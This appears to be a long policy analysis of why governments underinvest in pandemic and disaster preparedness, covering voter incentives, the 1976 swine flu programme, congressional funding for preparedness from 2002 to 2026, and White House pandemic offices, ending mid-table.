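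Honest officials can work this out too, and if they care enough about staying in office, they turn down even the useful projects. Self-serving officials also hold back, because spending would give them away. Nobody spends, and voters re-elect everyone. Voters know they are losing a net gain of 20 in one term out of five, or 4 per term on average. But any official who started spending would still look suspicious, because self-serving officials have more to gain from spending.

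Gailmard and Patty likewise find that voters are certain incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

People may be less willing to pay for prevention when they think leaders could profit from it. In an experiment reported in *Who Do You Trust* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), some players acted as citizens, who could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Others acted as leaders, who knew what prevention would cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when the rules let leaders profit from any excess contributions.

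However, respondents in Gilens and colleagues' study did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. Gilens and colleagues also point out that defence spending has high public support, even though it is hard to monitor and prepares for uncertain threats. Distrust may therefore matter more for particular projects than for prevention in general. Where it does matter, an independent audit might help by giving voters some of the information they lack in the model. An advertising campaign by the official who wants the money won't help much.

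### Learning from experience

People who have never experienced a disaster may also give it too little weight. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it out. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned them by trying it out.

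Much of the difference came from small samples. People typically tried each option only about seven times, and a large loss with a 10 percent chance of occurring on each try has a 48 percent chance of never occurring in seven tries. Similarly, on the estimates in the previous section, a public official with a 20-year career has a 42 to 82 percent chance of never seeing a severe pandemic.

Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, who study decisions about risk, list six biases in *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017):

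- **Myopia:** people focus on the near future.
- **Amnesia:** they forget past disasters quickly.
- **Optimism:** they expect to escape harm.
- **Inertia:** they stay with the default when unsure.
- **Simplification:** they consider only some of the relevant facts.
- **Herding:** they copy what others do.

In the 1990s, only 20 to 27 percent of households in high-risk American flood areas had flood insurance. After Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008 only 2 percent named them as the top concern. The questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

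However, a list of six biases can explain almost any failure after the fact. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others, whether they used people's own accounts or records of damage and injuries in their counties. This suggests that inexperience is not the main problem. Patience was a better predictor, although the most patient third of respondents gave only about $2 million more of the $100 million to preparedness than the least patient third.

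Information had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than the control group, which averaged $44 million. The increase is fairly small given the size of the claimed savings, and it was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

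In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the most extreme risks pose distinct problems: people struggle to imagine a catastrophe that has never happened, and their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. He adds that the threat of lawsuits or punishment can't deter someone from causing a disaster that would also destroy the courts. Ordinary pandemics fit this account only partly, since several have occurred within living memory.

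### When nothing happens

Successful prevention leaves little evidence that it was necessary. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The programmers who fixed the year 2000 computer bug saw the lack of serious problems as a success. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that did little beforehand also had few serious problems, and that it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. There were also real failures,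 including at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

The Y2K repairs surely prevented some failures, but no one can tell how many from the quiet New Year, which would have looked much the same if half the money had been wasted. An official who asks for credit after a year without a disaster has the same problem. One of the few solutions is to compare similar places that prepared to different degrees, as Healy and Malhotra did with counties, but this only works for disasters that happen often enough to compare.

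Some of the benefit of prevention also goes to other countries. A country that detects an outbreak early protects its neighbours, who don't have to pay for the laboratories, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. Reporting an outbreak can even hurt the country that does it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days.

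This *free riding* better explains the neglect of prevention in small countries than in the United States. Glennerster and colleagues found that advance vaccine capacity would pay off for the United States even if it acted alone, so it would be irrational not to invest just because foreigners would benefit too.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

The 1976 campaign shows what can happen to officials who do act on a warning. That February, a recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected several hundred soldiers, but nobody found it spreading outside the base.

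David Sencer, the head of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Ford agreed and announced the programme on 24 March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg later investigated the affair for the government. They reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, but that nobody gave Ford a number.

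Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Production had to start at once, but vaccination could have waited for another outbreak, and some scientists suggested storing the vaccine until then. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could cross the country faster than clinics could give the injections. That was a serious objection, but officials could still have agreed in advance on what evidence would make them stop.

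Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, and in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and several states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine.

Doctors later began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had been vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. Researchers eventually counted roughly 500 cases among them and estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

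Ford had lost the November election by then, mostly for other reasons. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer in early 1977. The government eventually paid about $90 million to people who said the vaccine had harmed them. If swine flu had spread, a side effect on this scale would have seemed minor by comparison.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Sencer expected the public to forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed one. Perhaps the public should, but he was wrong about what would happen to him. A false alarm like the one in 1976 has a named programme, a person in charge and identifiable victims. When a government misses a real threat, the mistake is usually spread across many small decisions by different people over several years, and the direct cause of the deaths is the disease.

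Officials can have reason to ignore warnings even when the public judges a missed disaster much more harshly than a false alarm. Suppose a warning has a 10 percent chance of being right. An official who acts on it has a 90 percent chance of raising a false alarm, while one who ignores it has a 10 percent chance of missing a disaster. The punishment for missing a disaster would have to be nine times as severe for the two choices to carry the same career risk. The official may also have changed jobs before the disaster happens.

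Voters do punish visible failures in a disaster. After Katrina, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early news coverage of the mishandled response outweighed the money. That coverage was mostly about late rescues rather than governments' years of neglecting the levees, so it gave later presidents a stronger reason to respond quickly than to prepare.

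Fear of blame can also slow the response. Sobel and Leeson (2006), in *Government's response to Hurricane Katrina*, list a bias towards excessive caution among the causes of FEMA's failures, along with layers of bureaucracy and the political use of relief money. Caution was therefore at most part of the problem.

### Reasonable grounds for spending little

Low spending on prevention is not always a mistake. Governments hear warnings about earthquakes, power cuts, asteroids, bank failures and many diseases, often from people whose budgets depend on those warnings. Since 1976, several outbreaks that prompted pandemic warnings have turned out less severe than feared. H5N1 bird flu alarmed governments in 2005 but never spread widely among people, and the 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than many had expected.

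Acting on a warning can be justified even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Ford asked for $135 million. At a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, the programme was worth its cost if it would have prevented at least $6.75 billion of harm in that event, or about 0.4 percent of American national income at the time. A severe pandemic could easily have done that much damage. But if the experts had overstated the risk tenfold, the programme would have needed to prevent $67.5 billion of harm. Nobody could check whether the experts had overstated the risk, so a finance ministry that heavily discounts such warnings isn't necessarily short-sighted.

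Governments can also spend too much on prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the September 11 attacks may be an example, since voters were frightened and could see the security measures. A politician who responded to every vivid warning would probably waste a lot of money.

The argument is strongest against long lists of measures with little evidence behind them. It is less convincing for flood defences that appear to save several times their cost, or for vaccine factories that would be worthwhile even if a pandemic were much less likely than experts think. If governments were sorting good warnings from bad ones, they would fund these measures first. Spending records suggest that they follow a simpler rule. In American counties, relief spending tracked both past damage and votes, but preparedness spending tracked neither.

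## How Congress funds preparedness: annual budgets, emergency money and the $65 billion plan

Preparedness advocates have usually won more from emergency spending bills than from the annual budget, even though people may already be falling ill by the time Congress passes those bills.

### The path of a dollar

Suppose that officials at CDC want another $100 million to help state health departments prepare for emergencies. The request goes through five stages:

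1. CDC puts the request to HHS, its parent department, and HHS puts it to the White House budget office. Either can reduce it before the president sends a budget to Congress.
2. The House and Senate appropriations committees each divide the year's total among twelve subcommittees.
3. The subcommittee for labour, health and education decides how much CDC gets under each broad heading, and lists amounts for individual programmes in an accompanying statement.
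4. Both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it. The deadline is 1 October, but Congress hasn't finished all its spending bills on time in decades, according to CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site. In the meantime it usually extends the old amounts.
5. The budget office releases the money, and CDC sends it to the states.

How Congress divides money among subcommittees matters a great deal to a small programme. Preparedness grants compete with cancer research and aid to schools, not with missile defence, even though supporters often describe the grants as national security spending. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the same problem under a different subcommittee.

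Legal limits on annual spending make the competition harder. Congress set limits for ten years in 2011 and for another two years in 2023. Under a limit, a subcommittee that adds $100 million for hospital readiness may have to cut $100 million elsewhere. Emergency money doesn't count against the limit. A legislator who wants more vaccine capacity may therefore find it easier to wait for an outbreak than to get the money in an ordinary year, even though vaccines would then arrive later.

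Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group, proposes a special budget category called "Health Defense Operations" in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Programmes central to health security would be exempt from the limits, which would remove the incentive to wait. But the limits exist to make legislators choose between programmes, and supporters of many others would want the same exemption.

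Cost estimates are another obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, counts what a programme will spend over the next ten years but rarely counts the savings from disasters it might prevent. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in COVID-19 relief. If a pandemic that severe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, as Glennerster and colleagues estimate, the expected cost to the Treasury is about $46 billion a year. A programme that reduced this by a tenth could cost $4.6 billion a year without adding to the deficit on average, but the official estimate would show only the spending.

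The budget office has some good reasons for caution. Nobody knows when the savings would come, a future Congress might spend just as much on relief anyway, and advocates of almost any programme can argue that it prevents something expensive.

Even mandatory funding isn't secure, because a later Congress can take it back. The 2010 law that created the Prevention and Public Health Fund set its funding at $2 billion a year from 2015. Congress later diverted part of the money to other purposes, including Medicare payments to doctors, and the fund had only $1.3 billion in 2025.

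### Emergency money and shrinking grants

Two annual grants support most state and local preparedness. CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme pays for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency staff in 62 health departments. These departments cover every state, four large cities or counties, and eight territories and associated states. ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program funds the same jurisdictions, which pass money to local coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and other organisations.

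Both programmes grew rapidly after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The table shows how much they awarded in selected years, according to Big Cities Health Coalition's *PAHPA* (2023), alongside the main emergency sums Congress approved around the same time.

| Fiscal year | State grants ($ million) | Hospital grants ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Emergency money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
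| 2002 | 900 | 130 | 1,030 | Response to the 2001 attacks |
| 2003 | 850 | 500 | 1,350 | – |
| 2006 | 766 | 460 | 1,226 | $6.1 billion for influenza |
| 2009 | 689 | 362 | 1,051 | $7.65 billion for H1N1 influenza |
| 2012 | 619 | 352 | 971 | – |
| 2015 | 612 | 232 | 844 | $5.4 billion for Ebola |
| 2018 | 606 | 232 | 838 | – |
| 2021 | 637 | 232 | 869 | COVID-19 relief |
| 2024 | 654 | 240 | 894 | – |

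The total fell by 34 percent between 2003 and 2024, or about 60 percent after inflation. Emergencies had little effect on it. The grants kept shrinking after the influenza money of 2006 and stayed flat after Ebola. After COVID-19, the state grants grew by only about 5 percent between 2020 and 2024, much less than inflation.

Congress appropriates more than the total of these awards, partly because the same budget lines fund related work. The hospital line, for example, also pays for regional disaster sites and a network of hospitals that can treat diseases like Ebola (Trust for America's Health, *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)*, 2026). But appropriations have fallen too. The line for state grants fell from $918 million in 2003 to $735 million in 2023, a drop of about half after inflation (Trust for America's Health, 2024).

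Emergency funding is much larger than annual preparedness funding. By spring 2021, CDC had provided states with $43.2 billion for COVID-19, according to Trust for America's Health (2021). That was about 69 times its ordinary preparedness funding to states in fiscal 2020, which was $626 million. Hospitals and other health care providers received more than $130 billion from a single relief law in 2020, when the Hospital Preparedness Program had $275.5 million.

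Large temporary sums are a poor substitute for smaller permanent ones when the main cost is staff. A health department can use a one-year grant to buy testing machines, but it will struggle to recruit an epidemiologist for a job that may end with the grant. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025) makes this argument for higher annual grants. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes the result of temporary funding in hospitals as a "short-term spike in resilience" followed by the loss of many of the gains.

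Some of the decline since 2003 was probably sensible, though. Funding peaked that year, when departments were still buying equipment in response to the attacks. In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), who were both senior health officials under President Obama, recall preparedness programmes with closets full of expensive new computers that couldn't communicate with each other, while the rest of the health department faced cuts.

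It is also hard to say how much readiness the country lost. HHS lists 15 abilities that public health systems should have in an emergency and four that health care systems should have. These include testing for a new pathogen at scale. Congress's auditors at GAO found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) that HHS doesn't collect or analyse information on whether states have these abilities. States must complete 34 activities to receive grants under one programme and 29 under the other, including exercises and written plans, but completing them doesn't prove that a state could handle an outbreak. A sceptical legislator can reasonably ask what the grants achieve for nearly $900 million a year. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to find out whether states have the abilities on its list.

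### Ebola, Zika and empty reserves

The 2014 Ebola outbreak illustrates how emergency money works. Congress cut the hospital programme in January 2014, and awards fell from $332 million to $229 million. That September a traveller from Liberia fell ill in Dallas, and two nurses who treated him caught the disease. Hospitals across the country struggled to manage their protective equipment and keep up with changing advice on isolation.

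In November, President Obama asked for about $6.2 billion. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in December, roughly half of it for HHS and most of the rest for work abroad. This was fast by congressional standards, but it came more than two months after the first American case. CDC used about $600 million of the money for a five-year effort to improve disease detection in other countries. This was preparedness spending, but like the rest of the money, it had an end date.

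Congress was slower to fund the response to Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can severely harm a developing fetus. Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season. Meanwhile, the administration paid for the response by borrowing from leftover Ebola money and taking $44 million from the state preparedness grants, which left states with less money to prepare for future outbreaks.

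A standing reserve would avoid some of this delay. The United States has had one in law for decades, the Public Health Emergency Fund, which the health secretary can use after declaring an emergency. But the fund last received an appropriation in 1993, according to HHS's budget request for 2024, *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*. Congress created a separate reserve at CDC for infectious diseases, starting with $50 million for 2019, less than 1 percent of what it had approved for Ebola.

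### Bush's influenza strategy of 2005

George W. Bush's influenza strategy is the best example of a president getting a large sum of money before a pandemic. By the usual account, it began in the summer of 2005, when Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, later recalled that he came back from holiday demanding a national plan.

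The book probably helped, but the administration was already worried. It had asked for $100 million for influenza vaccine supply in early 2003 and again in 2004. In October 2004, a production failure at one factory halved the country's supply of injectable flu vaccine for that winter. H5N1 bird flu was also spreading through Asia, and in July 2005 the administration asked for another $150 million for drugs and trial vaccines. After Hurricane Katrina struck in August, the president had another reason to avoid looking unprepared.

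On 1 November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, or about $10 billion in 2021 dollars. HHS was to receive $6.7 billion over three years, mostly to expand vaccine manufacturing in the United States. Officials wanted the capacity to make enough vaccine for every American within six months of an outbreak, and a stockpile of antiviral drugs for a quarter of the population. Only $644 million was for preparing federal, state and local government for a pandemic. Barry testified the next day at the Senate Appropriations Committee's hearing on the request, *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2005).

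The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) reports that Congress approved $3.8 billion in December 2005, slightly more than Bush had sought for the first year. Congress refused to fund the later years in advance, but added $2.3 billion in June 2006. Within eight months, the administration had about 85 percent of what it had asked for.

Both sums were emergency money in bills that legislators had other strong reasons to pass. The first also funded the Defense Department and hurricane recovery, and the second paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

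Regular budgets provided much less. For 2007 the administration asked for $352 million in ordinary influenza funding for HHS, and Congress specified $100 million, though the department may have found more within its general budget. Bush's last instalment, $1.2 billion for 2008, was never provided as emergency money. Congress tried to add $625 million for influenza to a war funding bill in 2007, but Bush vetoed it. When the House tried again, the White House objected to treating preparedness as an emergency. The administration's request was now in the regular budget, and Bush vetoed the health bill that contained $764 million of it. By late November, Congress still hadn't provided the money.

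Between 2004 and 2007, HHS received about $6 billion for pandemic influenza, 95 percent of it emergency money. The administration, the virus and the experts' advice were much the same throughout, so the type of bill seems to have strongly affected how much Congress provided. But alarm was fading by 2007 because H5N1 still wasn't spreading easily among people.

The money helped manufacturers expand and paid for a reserve supply of eggs in which to grow vaccine. Sharfstein and Lurie report that the United States used those eggs to make large quantities of vaccine when H1N1 influenza appeared in 2009. Most of it still arrived after infections had peaked that autumn. Sharfstein and Lurie also credit the search for better influenza vaccines with speeding up the mRNA technology that companies used against COVID-19.

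State and local health departments did less well. Tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 many departments had trouble tracking school absences or local vaccination rates. Sharfstein and Lurie conclude that the country bought vaccines and drugs without supporting the people who had to deliver them. They helped run the response they describe, and their history can't separate the effects of funding from those of management. But their conclusion is consistent with the way Congress funded preparedness, because one-off money is better suited to building factories than to paying salaries every year.

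### Biden's requests, 2021 to 2023

President Biden repeatedly asked Congress for more preparedness money and received much less than he requested. His first proposal, on 31 March 2021, was for $30 billion over four years, as part of an infrastructure plan worth about $2 trillion.

On 3 September the White House published a full programme costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Vaccines would receive $24.2 billion, treatments $11.8 billion and tests $5 billion, with the rest going to other areas, including early warning, protective equipment and laboratory safety. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, compared the programme to the Apollo moon programme and wanted a single office, a "mission control", to run it. The administration initially sought $15 billion.

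That first payment was supposed to come from Build Back Better, a huge bill on social programmes and climate change. Democrats planned to pass it by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. They had 50 senators and the vice president's deciding vote, so any one Democratic senator could block the bill.

*Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions in the Build Back Better* (2021), by the health policy research organisation KFF, compares two versions of the bill. The version that the House introduced in September included $15.8 billion for pandemic preparedness. The early November version included $3 billion: $1.4 billion for laboratories, $1.3 billion for vaccines, supplies and manufacturing, and $300 million for the Food and Drug Administration.

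KFF counted general public health separately from preparedness. Funding for general public health fell from $36 billion to $16.2 billion, of which only $7 billion was for health departments and CDC. Much of the rest was for training doctors and nurses. Most of the combined $19.2 billion for general public health and preparedness would have done little to prepare for a pandemic, though advocates can say that Congress was considering that amount for "public health and preparedness".

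The House passed the bill on 19 November. A month later Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, said he would vote against it, mainly because of its cost and rising inflation. Democrats passed parts of it in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which included no money for the pandemic plan.

In March 2022 the White House made its largest request yet: $88.2 billion over five years, including $40 billion for ASPR, $28 billion for CDC and $12.1 billion for medical research. It wanted the country to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat and make enough for everyone within 130. The money would have been mandatory spending, outside the annual limits, but Congress never passed the law needed to provide it. A year later the administration asked for $20 billion instead, and Congress did not provide that either.

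| Date | Total request or draft | For pandemic preparedness | For general public health | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | $7.1 billion over three years | All | None separately | Congress provided $6.1 billion by June 2006 |
| March 2021 | $30 billion over four years | All | None separately | Gave way to later proposals |
| 3 September 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, $15 billion of it first | Most | Some, within the total | Congress never funded it as a programme |
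| 27 September 2021 | $51.8 billion in the House bill | $15.8 billion | $36 billion | House leaders cut it within weeks |
| November 2021 | $19.2 billion in the revised bill | $3 billion | $16.2 billion | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | $60.2 billion | $28 billion for CDC, including disease surveillance | Congress did not act |
| March 2023 | $20 billion over five years | All, across four health agencies | None separately | Congress did not act |

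Congress did approve some preparedness measures in these years. The relief law of March 2021 included billions of dollars for public health workers, and CDC's core budget rose in 2022 and 2023. In December 2022 Congress also created a White House pandemic office, but it didn't provide the money for Lander's programme.

### Guarding Against Pandemics

The plan had a well-funded lobby. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional staff member, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for the full $30 billion. His brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of its work. The American Prospect reported that Gabe wanted the country to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of detecting an outbreak.

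The brothers belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good with their money. Many of its members think preventing global catastrophes is among the best uses of that money, because many lives are at stake and few people work on the problem. The movement's donors therefore supported both pandemic prevention and research on the safety of advanced AI. One of the largest donors was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had funded work on pandemics long before COVID-19.

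The group described its strategy in a fundraising post, *Guarding Against Pandemics*. Sam Bankman-Fried and others had already given it plenty of money for lobbying, but American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate or a conventional political committee. The group therefore needed many smaller donors to support sympathetic politicians in both parties, and it looked for them among effective altruists.

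After Build Back Better failed to provide the money, the brothers and their allies turned to elections. A political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million in 2022 on Carrick Flynn, an Oregon congressional candidate who had worked on AI policy and promised to prioritize pandemic prevention. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. Another project was a California ballot measure to fund a pandemic institute with a tax on very high incomes, but its sponsors withdrew it before the vote.

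FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Gabe Bankman-Fried left the group that month. A jury convicted his brother Sam of fraud a year later. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile on a website run by a conservative research group, puts the brothers' total spending on research, advocacy and political contributions at more than $70 million from 2021 until the collapse.

Congress dropped the money a year before the scandal, when the group was well funded and Sam Bankman-Fried was still welcome in Washington. The scandal therefore can't explain why the plan failed, though pandemic preparedness did lose its biggest political donor. The campaign had enough influence to get meetings and press coverage, but few voters were asking for the same thing.

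### Why Biden's plan failed

Competing priorities help explain why pandemic preparedness funding was cut, but not why the cut was so deep. Between September and November 2021, Democrats reduced Build Back Better from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which put nearly every programme at risk. If they had spread the cuts evenly, pandemic preparedness would have lost half its money, but it lost 81 percent, compared with 55 percent for general public health.

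Pandemic preparedness was probably cut more deeply because it had no organised constituency. In the November version, a single programme for training doctors at community clinics had $3.37 billion, more than the whole pandemic section. Clinics, medical schools and children's hospitals can tell their representatives exactly what they would lose, which the future victims of an unknown disease can't do. According to a second-hand account that is consistent with the funding figures, Gabe Bankman-Fried later said that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three issues, and that few if any had named pandemic preparedness.

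Gilens and colleagues surveyed Americans in the same period and found that most wanted the government to spend more on prevention. Legislators apparently saw little risk in disappointing them. A voter can favour pandemic preparedness without calling a congressional office about it or changing their vote.

Unspent relief money became a more serious obstacle in 2022. Congress had approved $1.9 trillion in March 2021, and some states still had large balances a year later. When the administration asked for more money for COVID-19 tests and treatments, House leaders proposed $15.6 billion and wanted to cover part of the cost by taking back aid that states were expecting. Members from those states objected, and the leaders dropped the whole proposal. In 2023 Congress cancelled more than $25 billion in unspent COVID-19 funds.

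Critics had a reasonable point, since an agency that hasn't spent its last grant has a weaker case for another. But relief money came with tight restrictions and deadlines. According to Sharfstein and Lurie, this made it hard to spend on permanent staff or better computer systems, which were much of what health departments lacked.

Distrust of health agencies is a less convincing explanation for the 2021 failure, because Build Back Better needed no Republican votes and Democrats cut the money. Distrust was widespread, though. CDC had botched its first COVID-19 test, and more than 20 state legislatures reduced health officials' emergency powers. Distrust probably mattered more after Republicans won the House in November 2022, but Congress had increased CDC's core budget that year, which is hard to reconcile with general distrust of the agency.

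Sharma and colleagues include fatigue among the causes of a worldwide cycle of "panic and neglect". The timing in Washington doesn't fit that cycle very well, because Democrats were cutting the pandemic money in the autumn of 2021, when more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. Legislators can't have forgotten about the disease, but they may have been tired of it or felt that they had already spent enormous sums on it. Either would make another $15 billion harder to win, even if legislators were still concerned about future pandemics.

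The contrast with 2005 suggests another explanation, that Biden's advisers chose the wrong bill. Bush's money was in a bill Congress had to pass to fund the military and rebuild after a hurricane, while opponents of Biden's bill could defeat it without losing anything they needed. Bush also asked for far less, and he asked before a pandemic, whereas Biden asked after Congress had spent trillions on one. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. Still, emergency bills passed with large majorities in 2020, and advocates might have had a better chance if they had asked for vaccine factories then.

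### Withdrawn grants and rejected cuts, 2025 and 2026

Under the second Trump administration, the dispute shifted from increasing preparedness funding to preserving what had already been provided. In late March 2025, HHS announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in CDC-managed COVID-19 grants, along with about $1 billion for mental health and addiction services. *Ready or Not*, an annual assessment from Trust for America's Health, reports that the largest part, $8.9 billion, supported laboratories and disease surveillance (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026).

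HHS defended cancelling the grants by arguing that the pandemic was over and that it shouldn't keep spending money on it. Congress had intended the grants to be temporary, but states were using them for general work on infectious disease and had made plans around them. The country had 2,285 measles cases that year, the most since 1991. Courts blocked the cancellations in the states that sued and in the District of Columbia, but the cases were unresolved at the end of 2025.

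In May 2025 the president asked Congress to cut HHS by $33 billion, or 26 percent. CDC would lose $3.6 billion and its preparedness branch would close, because the administration thought states could do the work better. The administration also proposed ending the $240 million hospital grants, as Infection Control Today (2025) reported.

States are supposed to lead in most emergencies, so there is some case for making them pay for their own preparation. But states can free ride on each other's laboratories, just as countries do, and a poor state with a weak laboratory endangers its neighbours. Federal grants are one way to deal with both problems.

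Even before Congress decided, states were receiving money late and in instalments. Virginia began its preparedness year on 1 July 2025 with 78 percent of its basic state grant, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Public Health Preparedness and Hospital Preparedness Program* (2025). It had received $5.2 million of a possible $7.8 million for hospitals, enough for eight months. In August, ASPR told states they could begin spending on the hospital programme while they waited for revised awards.

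Congress rejected most of the cuts. The final law, which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, gave CDC about $9.2 billion and HHS as a whole slightly more than before. The state grants stayed at $735 million, and the hospital line rose slightly to $307 million. The Senate passed the package 71 to 29. The House vote was closer, 217 to 214, but the main dispute by then was over immigration enforcement, not health.

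This was a better result for preparedness than anything Biden's plan had achieved, and it suggests that existing programmes have a constituency. Every state receives the grants, and governors, hospitals and health departments notice when someone tries to remove them. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, defended the final bill as strongly as the Democrats did. Persuading Congress to keep a programme seems much easier than persuading it to start one, at least when the programme sends money to every state.

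Legislators also tried to control how agencies carried out the spending law. In previous years, the detailed amounts for CDC programmes had usually been guidance in a separate document. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 law made them binding. It also set deadlines for some spending and required agencies to keep enough staff to do their work.

The conflict continued after Trump signed the law. Eight days later, on 11 February, Trust for America's Health's *United States Measles Elimination Status* (2026) carried a statement condemning the cancellation of hundreds of millions of dollars in CDC grants to states and communities. By May 2026 CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff than in September 2024, a drop of roughly 28 percent, even though its budget was nearly unchanged. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that local officials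 no longer assume that budgeted money will stay. Departments that cannot count on their budgets will be slow to hire, even when Congress has approved the money.

For 2027 the administration again proposed large cuts, requesting $5.485 billion for CDC's core programmes, about 41 percent less than in 2026. Part of the difference is due to programmes moving to other agencies. After allowing for those transfers, Trust for America's Health calculates a cut of about $2.86 billion, or 31 percent, including less money for state and local preparedness. The request would protect or increase funding for some related work, such as parts of disease surveillance and immunisation.

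Public health experts told The Nation's Health, the newspaper of the American Public Health Association, that they were confident Congress would reject the reorganisation. In September 2026 Trust for America's Health warned that another year of flat funding would still weaken the system if agencies kept losing staff and grants kept arriving late. The administration also wants to abolish the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which would leave CDC's core programmes almost entirely dependent on Congress's annual budget vote.

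## White House pandemic offices, 1998 to 2026

When a new disease appears, several agencies have a claim to lead the response and none can give orders to the others. Since 1998, presidents have used a small White House staff to coordinate them. Every change of party in the White House since then has led to that staff's closure, merger or revival.

### What a coordinating office does

Bird flu in dairy cattle, first detected in March 2024, illustrates the problem. The Agriculture Department is responsible for the cows, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the milk, CDC for tracking infections in farm workers, and ASPR for stockpiled drugs and vaccines. The agriculture secretary worries about farmers' incomes and the health secretary about infections, and neither outranks the other. If CDC wants to test workers and farm owners object, somebody has to decide how hard the government should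 press for testing.

A dispute like this normally goes up through a series of meetings:

1. A White House official calls experts from the agencies together to agree on the facts and the options.
2. Whatever they can't settle goes to the deputy heads of the departments.
3. The secretaries themselves take up what remains.
4. The president decides the rest.

The official who chairs the first meeting chooses who attends, what they discuss and when to refer a question to more senior officials. Without that official, the agencies can still talk to one another, but a draft policy that one department dislikes may stall for months. A former official told NOTUS that somebody has to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

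### From Clinton to Obama

In 1998 Kenneth Bernard, a Public Health Service doctor, joined Bill Clinton's National Security Council (NSC) as its adviser on international health. George W. Bush's administration dropped the post in 2001. After the anthrax letters that autumn, it created a biodefence directorate in the new Homeland Security Council, a counterpart to the NSC, and brought Bernard back to run it. The directorate later coordinated Bush's 2005 influenza strategy.

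Barack Obama merged the staffs of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council in May 2009, a month after the government declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza. Pandemics became one subject among several in a broader directorate. When Ebola reached Dallas in 2014, Obama had to appoint a temporary coordinator, Ron Klain, from outside the government. The administration then formed a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, with its own senior director, hoping the next president wouldn't have to improvise.

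| Period | Who had the job | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
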